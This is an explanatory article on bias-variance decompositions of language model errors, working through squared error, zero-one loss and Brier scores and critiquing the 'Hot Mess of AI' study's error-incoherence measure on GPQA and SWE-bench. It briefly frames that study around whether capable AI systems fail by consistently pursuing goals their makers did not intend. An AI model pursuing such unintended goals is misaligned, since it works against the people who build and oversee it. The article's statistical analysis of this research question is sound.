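# Bias-variance decomposition of errors for discrete and open-ended language model outputs

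## Steady error and variable error in a model's repeated answers

A bias-variance decomposition splits a predictor's average error into bias, the error of its typical prediction, and variance, the scatter of its individual predictions around that typical one. Statisticians developed the idea to study how models learn from limited data. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They normally pick each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so a model asked the same question twenty times may give several different answers.

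Suppose two models each answer a four-option question 20 times, and option A is correct. Both choose A on 6 runs, so both are wrong 70% of the time. On the other 14 runs, one model, the steady model, always chooses B. The other, the scattering model, chooses B 5 times, C 5 times and D 4 times. A user who took each model's most frequent answer would get the wrong answer, B, from the steady model and the correct answer, A, from the scattering model, where A leads by one vote.

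A model's answer distribution is the share of its answers that falls on each option. It is (0.30, 0.70, 0, 0) for the steady model and (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) for the scattering one. The share of correct answers, p_g, is 0.30 for both. The modal answer is the one a model gives most often, and its share, p_m, is 0.70 for the steady model and 0.30 for the scattering one.

### Squared error, first for a number and then for a choice

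The arithmetic is easiest when the answer is a single number, such as a year. Let *y* be the correct number, *f* the model's answer on one run and *m* the mean of its answers over many runs. The error on one run is

$$f - y = (f - m) + (m - y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(f-y)^2 = (f-m)^2 + 2(f-m)(m-y) + (m-y)^2.$$

Now average over runs, writing E for the average. The quantity *m* − *y* is the same on every run, and *f* − *m* averages to zero because *m* is the mean, so the middle term drops out:

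$$E[(f-y)^2] = (m-y)^2 + E[(f-m)^2].$$

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the last term is the variance. The variance term does not contain the correct answer *y*, so one can compute it without knowing *y*.

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation named Kreeda Bharti was established. The correct year is 1992, and at default settings the model's answers were 1991.7 ± 8.4. If 8.4 is the standard deviation, the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 8.4² = 70.56, so almost all of the error is variance. With the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are) at zero, the model answered 1986 every time, giving a squared bias of 36 and no variance. The mean was further from the correct year than at default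 settings, but the total error was smaller, at 36 compared with 70.65.

Letters have no mean, so a multiple-choice answer needs a numerical form first. The usual one is the one-hot vector, a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others: B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The average of a model's one-hot vectors is simply its answer distribution, and the derivation above holds for each position in the list separately. For the steady model the average is (0.30, 0.70, 0, 0) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 and a variance of 0.42. For the scattering model the squared bias is 0.655 and the variance 0.745. Both pairs add up to 1.40, as they must for two models with the same error rate, but variance makes up 30% of the error in the steady model and 53% in the scattering one. (The steady model has some variance because its six correct answers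 also depart from its average.)

Both calculations used the mean as the central prediction, which stands for the model's typical behaviour. That choice follows from squared error. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) define the central prediction more generally as the one with the smallest expected loss against the model's individual predictions. For some losses this is a mode or a normalised geometric mean, and the same twenty answers can then split differently into bias and variance. Wood and colleagues also point out that the square in "squared bias" is an artefact of squared loss, and they write "bias" for every loss.

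### What varies from one prediction to the next

To average over "runs", we have to specify what changes between them. In the classical theory, it is the training data. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, derived the same identity for a predictor fitted to a training set, averaging over all the training sets of that size that might have been drawn. Variance in their sense is how much the predictor changes with the particular training set. A curve that runs through every noisy data point has little bias at those points but a lot of variance, while a function fixed in advance, without looking at the data, has no variance and probably a large bias. This is the familiar trade-off, in which a more flexible model lowers the bias and raises the variance. Other parts of training can also vary, such as the network's starting weights, as Wood and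 colleagues note, but each draw is still a newly trained model.

Most researchers can easily ask a large language model a question thirty times but can't retrain it thirty times, so work on repeated answers keeps one trained model fixed and averages over the randomness of its sampling, and sometimes over variations of the prompt. The hardware also adds a little randomness. Piratla and colleagues mention that the scores from which a model draws its tokens can differ between two uses of the same prompt because of floating-point errors or errors in "expert routing", the step in some models that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

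Measuring variance over repeated answers from one model, rather than over models trained on different data, changes whether some errors count as bias or variance. If a model learned a wrong founding date from one bad web page and repeats it on every run, that error is entirely bias under resampling. Under the classical definition, part of it may well be variance, because a model trained without that page could have given a different answer. Low variance over repeated answers is therefore no evidence about what retraining would do, and applying the classical trade-off to repeated answers requires a separate argument.

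The classical decomposition also has a third term, for noise in the correct answers. Studies of language models usually set this term to zero, on the assumption that each question has one correct answer and that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will appear to have a large bias.

### Error-incoherence as a ratio of sums

The study that made this decomposition prominent for language models is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Their main measure is error-incoherence, the variance as a proportion of the total error, with each summed over a set of questions before the division:

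$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model never departs from its central prediction, so that all its errors repeat. A value of 1 means that bias contributes nothing. (An earlier version of the study had plain "incoherence", a word that drew objections in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*.)

Averaging each question's ratio of variance to error can give a different result from dividing the total variance by the total error. The Kreeda Bharti question has a variance of 70.56 and an error of 70.65, for a ratio of 0.999. Piratla and colleagues also asked in what year Lake Fucino was declared drained. The correct year is 1878 and Gemini's answers came to 1875 ± 5, for a squared bias of 9, a variance of 25, an error of 34 and a ratio of 0.735. The average of the two ratios is 0.87, while the ratio of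 the totals is 95.56/104.65, or 0.91.

The gap is small because the two errors are of similar size, and it can be far larger when they differ. For example, a model might give the same answer to one question every time, 20 years off (squared error 400, variance 0), and be right on average on another, with a standard deviation of 2 years (mean squared error 4, variance 4). The average of the two ratios of variance to error is then 0.5, but the ratio of total variance to total error is about 0.01.

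In general, the ratio of sums is an average of the per-question ratios, weighted by each question's share of the total error. A question that the model always gets right has no weight. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a question the model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. Because the measure is a proportion, it does not measure how often a model errs, so a model that is wrong on one run in a thousand can score higher than one that is wrong most of the time.

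### The design of the Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues investigated whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal their makers did not intend, or by acting inconsistently and serving no goal, like a "hot mess". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, had used that phrase in a 2023 blog post, where he argued that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. They link bias with consistent failure and variance with inconsistent failure, and measure how the proportion between the two changes as models reason for longer, take more actions or grow in size.

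The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose range of sizes up to 32 billion parameters allowed comparisons by scale. Hägele and colleagues describe these as frontier models as of summer 2025. All have since been superseded, and by October 2026 Graham and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4.

Bias is defined only relative to a target, so the team chose tasks with clear targets wherever it could. For the same reason, it preferred answer keys and unit tests to another language model's judgments. The table shows what counted as one sample in each task and what differed between samples.

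| Task | One sample | What differs between samples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge) | An answer to a multiple-choice question | 10 sets of worked examples in the prompt, 3 draws for each | Kullback-Leibler divergence, a distance between distributions that uses logarithms |
| Model-Written Evals (questions about AI safety), with options | A choice of option | 30 draws from the same prompt | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
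| The same questions without options | A written answer | 30 draws from the same prompt | Variance of numerical representations of the text; no bias |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) | An attempt to fix the code | 30 runs | Squared error over unit tests |
| Synthetic optimisation | A path of steps towards the minimum of a function | 4,096 starting points | Distance of the final point from the minimum |

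For the synthetic task, the team trained its own small networks, from about 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, and ran them without random sampling. "Variance" in the table therefore covers three things: the effect of random sampling alone, the combined effect of random sampling and the examples in the prompt, and the effect of the starting point. High variance on GPQA and high variance on SWE-bench may have different sources.

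### What an explanation from the inside would need

All these measurements describe a model's outputs. To explain them, a researcher would search the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, for something that correlates with steady or variable error. Hägele and colleagues leave mechanisms to further research. That research would need a well-defined quantity for each question, but the study reports error-incoherence for a whole set of questions.

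Dividing variance by error for each question does not fix this. If a model is right on every run, the ratio is 0/0. If it is wrong once in 30 runs, the ratio under squared error jumps to 0.97, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Variance and p_m are better candidates because both have a value on every question and change little with one stray answer. Unlike bias, neither depends on the answer key. Correcting a mistake in the key changes the bias but none of the model's hidden states.

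Too few samples can also make the estimates unreliable. To check that 30 were enough, Hägele and colleagues drew 100 answers per GPQA question from o3-mini and resampled from them. Estimates averaged over all the questions settled at around 30 samples, but estimates for single questions may not have. With 30 independent answers, an estimate of a share whose true value is 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.08, and a wrong answer that the model gives 2% of the time will be missing from 55% of such batches. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces this noise, but it remains in a study that tries to match each question's spread to a hidden state.

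On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers to each question come from ten different prompts, and each prompt puts the model in a different hidden state before it begins to answer. The variance computed from these answers therefore covers ten states. Computing it separately for each prompt would leave only three answers per estimate. Under squared error, estimating the mean and the variance from the same three answers shifts, on average, a third of the true variance into the squared bias. With 30 answers to one exact prompt, the shift is a thirtieth.

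## Unit tests in SWE-bench: squared error on pass and fail

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. It either passes or fails, so each test scores a run of the model as 1 or 0, and squared error applies directly. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in the Hot Mess study, has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests.

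Each task has two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the fix. *SWE-bench* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, included these regression tests to catch changes that break something else. A model solves a task only if every test passes.

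### Coverage error

Hägele and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task. The model worked as a ReAct agent, alternating between reasoning and typing commands in a minimal command-line environment. Each run had a limit of 250 messages and one hour. If a run reached either limit, the team recorded all tests as unchanged, with the pass-to-pass tests passing and the fail-to-pass tests failing. Runs that reach a limit for different reasons therefore get identical results.

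Suppose task *i* has $T_i$ tests and *R* runs. Let $y_{r,j}$ be 1 if test *j* passes in run *r* and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar{y}_j$ be the share of runs in which test *j* passes. The target is a list of all 1s. Hägele and colleagues call the mean squared distance from it the coverage error, and split it as follows:

$$\frac{1}{RT_i}\sum_{r,j}(1-y_{r,j})^2 = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_j(1-\bar{y}_j)^2 + \frac{1}{RT_i}\sum_{r,j}(y_{r,j}-\bar{y}_j)^2.$$

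The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing by $T_i$ gives each task the same maximum contribution to the total error, whether it has four tests or 400.

For a single test with pass rate *p*, a failure costs 1 and a pass costs 0, so the error is 1 − *p*. The mean result is *p* and the target is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². That leaves *p*(1 − *p*) for the variance, and

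$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

The error-incoherence of a single test is its pass rate. A test that passes on 27 of 30 runs has a value of 0.9, and one that passes on 3 of 30 has a value of 0.1, although both have a variance of 0.09. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), which uses a related decomposition, similarly warns that once predictions are reduced to right or wrong, the variance terms mostly reflect the variability of a coin toss with the same success rate. Pass-or-fail scoring would also give the steady and scattering models from the previous section the same error-incoherence, 0.30, whereas squared error over all four options (the Brier score) separates them.

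Over many tests, with equal weights for simplicity, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}.$$

For two tests with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the variances are 0.09 and 0.16 and the errors are 0.1 and 0.8. Error-incoherence is total variance divided by total error, 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28. This is lower than the average pass rate of 0.55 because the test that fails more often has eight times the weight. If one picks a failure at random from all the failures and runs the model again, error-incoherence is the chance that the same test passes.

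Over a set of tests, error-incoherence can distinguish models with the same average pass rate. A model that always passes half the tests and never passes the other half has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

A third test that the model never passes adds 1 to the total error and nothing to the variance, so error-incoherence falls from 0.28 to 0.25/1.90, or 0.13. A stronger model that passes the three tests at rates of 0.95, 0.8 and 1 would have a lower variance, about 0.21, and a total error of only 0.25. Its error-incoherence would be 0.83, about six times as high, even though it is more accurate and less variable.

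Published results from real agents show the same effect, with each task counted as one pass-or-fail item. Coding studies often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task. The difference between pass@2 and pass@1 is exactly the average of *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{pass@2} - \text{pass@1}}{1 - \text{pass@1}}.$$

In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent built on GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 17.94% and a pass@2 of 23.89%, which gives 0.07.

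Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten per task for each configuration. They highlight pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five do. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks with mixed results in five runs. For a task with solve rate *p*, the chance of a mixed result is 5*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]. Since the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is at most 1/4, it is between 1/5 and 4/15 of the mixed share. The mixed share is 37.4% for DeepSWE-Preview, an open model tuned for coding, and 27.1% for the larger Devstral 2.

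| Agent | Solved per run | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with SWE-agent | 17.9% | 0.060 | 0.07 |
| DeepSWE-Preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Devstral 2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 0.054 to 0.072 | 0.15 to 0.20 |

Devstral 2 varies less from run to run than DeepSWE-Preview, but its error-incoherence is almost certainly higher. This comparison only illustrates the arithmetic, because the agents also differ in their tools and sampling settings. The GPT-4 figures also come from SWE-bench Lite, which is a different selection of tasks.

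Other measures of consistency can rank models the opposite way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for a task the agent always or never solves and 0 for a task it solves half the time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ranked four models by the relative variation between their runs on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude varied least, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. On a subset of ten tasks, Claude solved 58%, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%, so there the more accurate models were also more consistent.

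These results don't contradict the Hot Mess study, because error-incoherence is separate from how consistent a model's successful runs are, as Sohl-Dickstein wrote in reply to criticism.

### Tests that almost never pass

A test that never passes has the largest possible weight, so it matters whether the failures come from the model's limits or from faults in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

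The tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A valid fix that uses another name causes an import error, which stops the whole test file from running. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one problem but has tests for three. A model that submits a valid fix to such a task on every run will fail the same tests every time, and all of that error will count as bias.

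Training data can have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details about that parameter from the project's release notes. If remembering such details lets a model sometimes pass a test that it would otherwise always fail, its error-incoherence rises.

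OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and found flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Switching to SWE-Bench Pro would therefore not remove the problem of flawed tasks.

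### More actions, higher error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues sorted the tasks by the average number of actions a model took, divided them into equal groups and computed error-incoherence for each. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. o3-mini had the lowest baseline and the steepest slope, while o4-mini had a higher baseline and a gentler slope. Sorting by output tokens or reasoning length gave similar trends.

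Coverage error also rose with the number of actions. On a single test, a higher error means a lower pass rate and therefore a *lower* error-incoherence, so higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation for the finding. Variance must have grown faster than total error.

Regression tests might account for part of the trend. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), a dataset of similar tasks, the medians are 2 fail-to-pass tests and 22 pass-to-pass tests. On a task with those numbers, an agent that never fixes the issue but never breaks anything either has a coverage error of 2/24, or 0.083, all of it bias. If the agent instead makes a bad edit on 3 of 30 runs that leaves all 24 tests failing, the error rises to 0.175 and error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.47, although the agent never solves the task in either case. Longer runs give an agent more chances to make such an edit. Computing error-incoherence for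 the fail-to-pass tests alone would show how much of the trend remains.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe a real edit of this type. In two runs on the same task from the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of its response and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run, it searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the Python syntax. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

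o3-mini differs from the other models in one respect. It performed badly overall, but its share of fully solved tasks *rose* with the number of actions. Its low baseline is what one would expect of a weak model with many tests that never pass. If some of those tests begin to pass occasionally on the tasks where it takes more actions, error-incoherence goes up for that reason alone. The steep slope may therefore partly reflect o3-mini's greater success on those tasks.

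Tasks that need many actions also tend to be harder. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each task at the median number of actions, so that both halves contained the same tasks. The scores were similar, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the half with more actions. If the average pass rate on individual tests was also similar, the longer runs must have had less extreme pass rates.

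*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects to this method of splitting runs, mainly for multiple-choice questions. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one, so the difference might come from the questions rather than the models. The same could be true of code, where a longer run leaves room for more kinds of edit. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent that has made a bad edit may take more actions to repair it. The split is good evidence that longer runs on the same task are associated with a larger share of variance, but it doesn't show that making an agent work longer would increase that share.

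### What a list of passes and failures leaves out

The coverage error treats each test separately, although tests on the same task often pass or fail together. Suppose a task has ten tests, each with a pass rate of 0.5. The agent solves the task on half its runs if the tests always pass or fail together, but only about once in a thousand runs if they are independent. In both cases, the squared bias and the variance are 0.25 each, so error-incoherence is 0.5. If the whole task were scored as a single item, error-incoherence would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

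Different mistakes can also produce the same list of results. An agent might write 30 different wrong patches (sets of code changes) that all fail the same two tests. The decomposition would give it zero variance and the same bias as an agent that submitted one of those patches 30 times. This matters for the Hot Mess study's question because an agent that consistently fails the same tests may not be consistently trying to do the same thing.

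Some wrong patches pass every test. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which the developers' fix changed two related functions. The agent Trae changed only one, so the other still expected the old format, but the patch passed every test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of the passing patches it examined behaved differently from the developers' fix in some situation. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, but any that are add nothing to bias or variance.

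Comparing the programs' outputs, and not just whether they pass, would recover some of this information. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) takes this approach. If two generated programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong, so the rate of disagreement gives a lower bound on the error rate without an answer key. Disagreement can also reveal that two programs are wrong in different ways when both are marked "fail".

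## A multiple-choice question scored right or wrong

Most benchmarks give no partial credit on a multiple-choice question. A correct answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, which statisticians call zero-one loss. Suppose a model answers one four-option question ten times:

| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The modal answer is A, with a share p_m of 0.5. The model's error rate is 0.5 if A is correct and 0.7 if B is correct.

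Statisticians agree on how to split squared error into bias and variance, but not on how to split zero-one loss. Zor and Windeatt (2021), in *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification*, still found no universally accepted framework. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, explains that several descriptions of variance give the same number under squared error but different numbers under other losses. For example, variance can be described as the average loss of the answers measured against the central prediction, or as the extra loss from giving varied answers instead of always giving the central prediction.

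In the table where B is correct, the central prediction is A. Half of the answers differ from A, so the variance is 0.5 by the first description. A model that always answered A would be wrong every time, while this one is wrong 70% of the time. Variation lowers the loss by 0.3, so the variance is −0.3 by the second description.

### The modal answer as the central prediction

The decomposition that the Hot Mess study uses for zero-one loss comes from Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2000). Domingos uses the same general definition of the central prediction as Wood and colleagues, which is the prediction with the smallest average loss against the model's own answers. Under zero-one loss, that is the modal answer. Bias is the loss of the modal answer, so it is either 0 or 1. Variance is the share of answers that differ from the mode, 1 − p_m, which is 0.5 for the table whichever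 option is correct.

If the mode is correct, every other answer is an error. When A is the correct answer, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.5, which add up to the error rate of 0.5.

If the mode is wrong, the model can only be right by departing from it. Let *c* be the chance that an answer is correct, given that it departs from the mode. The share of correct answers is then *c* times the variance, and

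$$\text{error} = 1 - c\,(1-p_m).$$

If B is correct, five answers differ from A and three of them are right, so *c* is 0.6 and the error is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If C is correct, *c* is 0.4 and the error is 0.8. If D is correct, *c* is 0, so the variance does not affect the error.

In practice, variance can greatly reduce errors on questions where the mode is wrong. Domingos trained decision trees, which classify an example by a series of simple tests, on 100 resampled versions of each of 30 data sets. When he limited the depth of the trees, variance removed enough errors where the mode was wrong to typically offset a large fraction of the errors it added elsewhere.

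Zero-one bias is also the error of a majority vote in which the most popular option wins, even with less than half the votes. Voting over the ten answers would cut the error from 0.5 to 0 if A is correct, and raise it from 0.7 to 1 if B is correct.

A definition based on the mode makes the bias jump. Suppose B is correct and one of the five A answers changes to B, leaving A and B tied with four each. The error rate falls only from 0.7 to 0.6, but the bias now depends on the tie-breaking rule. Domingos's published code picks the tied option that is numbered first, so the bias would be 1 with the options in their present order and 0 if A and B swapped places.

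### More than two options

Hägele and colleagues take their zero-one formula from Domingos, but write it as bias plus *a* times variance, where *a* is either 1 or −1. If B is the correct answer in the table, this gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 0.7, because it in effect counts the two C answers as correct.

Domingos proves the plus-or-minus-1 version only for two options. With two options, any answer that differs from a wrong mode must be correct, so *c* is always 1. The theorem for more options has −*c* in place of −1. According to comments in the code, *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss* (2000), with more than two classes one has to weight the variance on biased examples by the chance that an answer that differs from the mode is correct. GPQA and MMLU questions have four options, so the printed formula fails whenever the mode is wrong and some of the answers that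 differ from it are wrong too. The mistake doesn't affect the zero-one bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues report, because neither quantity contains the factor.

The number of options also changes how much variance can help. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is wrong, and the model gives a different answer half the time. With two options, those other answers are all correct, so the error rate is 0.5. With four options and the other answers spread evenly over the remaining three, only a third of them are correct, so the error rate is 0.83. Domingos notes in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* that with more than two classes, not all variance on a biased example reduces the loss.

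### Negative variance

The first decomposition for zero-one loss was the work of Kong and Dietterich (1995), in *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance*. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, give a version that needs only the error rate. Bias is 1 if the error rate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and variance is the error rate minus the bias. With B correct, the variance is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. With A correct, the error rate is exactly 0.5, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.5. (James restates the rule with "at least 0.5", which would make them 1 and −0.5.)

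Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, listed the possibility of negative variance among the older method's major shortcomings. Under squared error, variance is an average of squares and can't be negative. Domingos partly defends the older method because variation does reduce the error when the mode is wrong, so a minus sign has to appear somewhere. He puts it in the factor that multiplies the variance, so the variance itself is never negative.

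A total over many examples can hide the negative values. Dietterich and Kong trained the decision-tree program C4.5 on 200 training sets from a simple two-class problem and tested it on 22,801 points. The average tree made 536 errors, which they split into 297 from bias and 239 from variance. The 239 is the number of errors on points that most trees got right, minus the number of correct answers on points that most trees got wrong.

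With four options, Dietterich and Kong's rule has a more serious problem than negative variance, because it can give the same result for a model whose most common answer is correct and one whose most common answer is wrong. A correct answer can be the mode with a share well below 0.5, as it was for the scattering model in the first section. That model and the steady model both have an error rate of 0.7, so the rule gives both a bias of 1 and a variance of −0.3. Domingos's decomposition gives the steady model a bias of 1 and the scattering model a bias of 0.

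### Variance and the effect of variance

James keeps both numbers from the table, 0.5 and −0.3, and gives them different names. The "variance" is the average loss against the central prediction, as in Domingos's definition. James requires it to depend only on the model's predictions, to be zero when they never change, and to be positive otherwise. The "variance effect" is the change in error from giving the varied predictions instead of always giving the central one. Bias has a similar counterpart, the "systematic effect", the error added by always giving the central prediction instead of the best possible one.

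If B is correct, the variance in the table is 0.5 and the variance effect is −0.3, while the bias and the systematic effect are both 1. If A is correct, the variance is still 0.5, but the variance effect is +0.5, and the bias and the systematic effect are both 0. The error always equals the sum of the two effects, plus a noise term if the correct answer is uncertain. The bias and the variance generally don't add up to the error in this way.

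James also shows that variance can increase the error even where the mode is wrong, but the example depends on the correct answer being uncertain. Class 0 is correct 50% of the time, class 1 40% and class 2 10%. Two classifiers both choose class 1 half the time. The first chooses class 0 40% of the time and class 2 10%, while the second chooses class 0 10% of the time and class 2 40%. Both have a variance of 0.5. Always choosing class 1 would give an error rate of 0.60, while the classifiers' error rates are 0.59 and 0.71, so the variance effects are −0.01 and +0.11. On a benchmark question with one correct option, variance can reduce the error when the mode is wrong but cannot increase it, because a model that always gave the mode would already be wrong every time.

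One of James's simulations, with ten overlapping classes and a decision tree limited to five leaves, shows how much the choice of definition matters. The tree's error rate was 57.1%, of which 20.5 percentage points were unavoidable. Dietterich and Kong's definition gave a bias of 73.3% and a variance of −16.1%. Kohavi and Wolpert's gave a variance of 27.7%. James's own definitions gave a variance of 43.8% and a variance effect of 19.1%.

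In another simulation, with 26 classes, James found a correlation of 99% between variance and variance effect across seven classifiers. The classifiers' modal prediction differed from the best possible one on at most 8.5% of the input space, and variance nearly equals its effect on the error when the modal prediction is almost always right. The correlation could be much weaker on a benchmark hard enough for the modal answer to be wrong on many questions.

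### Squared error on the choices

Kohavi and Wolpert avoided negative variance by giving up the mode. Their terms compare the whole answer distribution with the correct answer. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers on option *k*, and let $t_k$ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Then

$$\text{squared bias} = \tfrac12\sum_k (t_k-p_k)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

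With B correct, the squared bias is half of 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2², or 0.39, and the variance is half of 1 − 0.38, or 0.31. They add up to the error rate of 0.70. With A correct, the squared bias falls to 0.19 and the variance stays at 0.31, so they add up to 0.50. The terms need no extra factor and change gradually. If B is correct and one A answer becomes a B answer, creating the tie, the squared bias falls from 0.39 to 0.28, while Domingos's bias either stays at 1 or drops to 0.

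These terms are half of those from the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a list of answer probabilities and the one-hot correct answer. A wrong one-hot answer differs from the correct one by 1 in each of two positions, so its Brier score is 2, while its zero-one loss is 1. When B is correct, the ten answers have a squared bias of 0.78 and a variance of 0.62 under the Brier score, for a total of 1.40. The first section used this unhalved form for the steady and scattering models.

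Halving does not change error-incoherence, which is 0.31/0.70 = 0.44 if B is correct and 0.31/0.50 = 0.62 if A is correct. The model behaves identically in both cases, and its error-incoherence is higher when A is correct only because the same variance is divided by a smaller error.

The match between the Brier score and the error rate holds only for one-hot answers. Hägele and colleagues also ran a version of their tests in which the model had to state a probability for each option. Suppose B is correct and a model states (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) on every run. The average prediction would be the same as for the ten answers in the table, so the squared bias would still be 0.78, but the variance would be 0. The total would fall from 1.40 to 0.78, and error-incoherence from 0.44 to 0. A model that states its uncertainty as probabilities can therefore get a much lower error-incoherence score than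 one that expresses the same uncertainty by changing its answer between runs.

Stated probabilities also complicate the zero-one measure. Hägele and colleagues define its central prediction as the option with the highest average probability, which may not be the one the model ranks first most often. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 on two runs and 0 on a third, with the rest on B, it ranks A first on two of the three runs. But B has the higher average probability, 0.6 to A's 0.4, so B is the central prediction. The zero-one variance is therefore 2/3, whereas it would be 1/3 if A were the central prediction.

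Critics of Kohavi and Wolpert's definition mostly object to how it treats uncertain correct answers. Suppose one of two options is correct 60% of the time. A classifier that always chooses it has the lowest possible error rate, 0.4, but its squared bias is 0.16 because its answer distribution of (1, 0) doesn't match (0.6, 0.4). James and Domingos consider this a serious fault. It disappears when each question has exactly one correct option, as Hägele and colleagues assume, because the best classifier then matches the target exactly. Domingos also argues that a loss of 0 or 1 should lead to a bias of 0 or 1. That is a preference about what bias should mean, and its drawback is that the bias jumps suddenly at a tie.

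### Estimates from a small number of answers

Kohavi and Wolpert pointed out that estimates of their terms are biased when the shares in a sample, such as these ten answers, stand in for the model's true probabilities, and they showed how to correct them. If an option's true probability is *p*, the square of its observed share in *n* independent answers averages *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is too large. The variance formula subtracts these squares, so its estimate averages (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance. On average, the squared bias is overestimated by as much as the variance is underestimated.

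The correction multiplies the variance by *n*/(*n* − 1) and subtracts the increase from the squared bias. For the table, the variance rises from 0.31 to 0.344. If B is correct, the squared bias falls from 0.39 to 0.356 and error-incoherence rises from 0.44 to 0.49. If A is correct, the squared bias falls from 0.19 to 0.156 and error-incoherence rises from 0.62 to 0.69.

The corrected variance also equals half the fraction of answer pairs that disagree. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and in 31 of them the two answers differ, so the variance is half of 31/45, or 0.344. The uncorrected formula gives a lower value because it also includes each answer paired with itself, and those pairs always agree.

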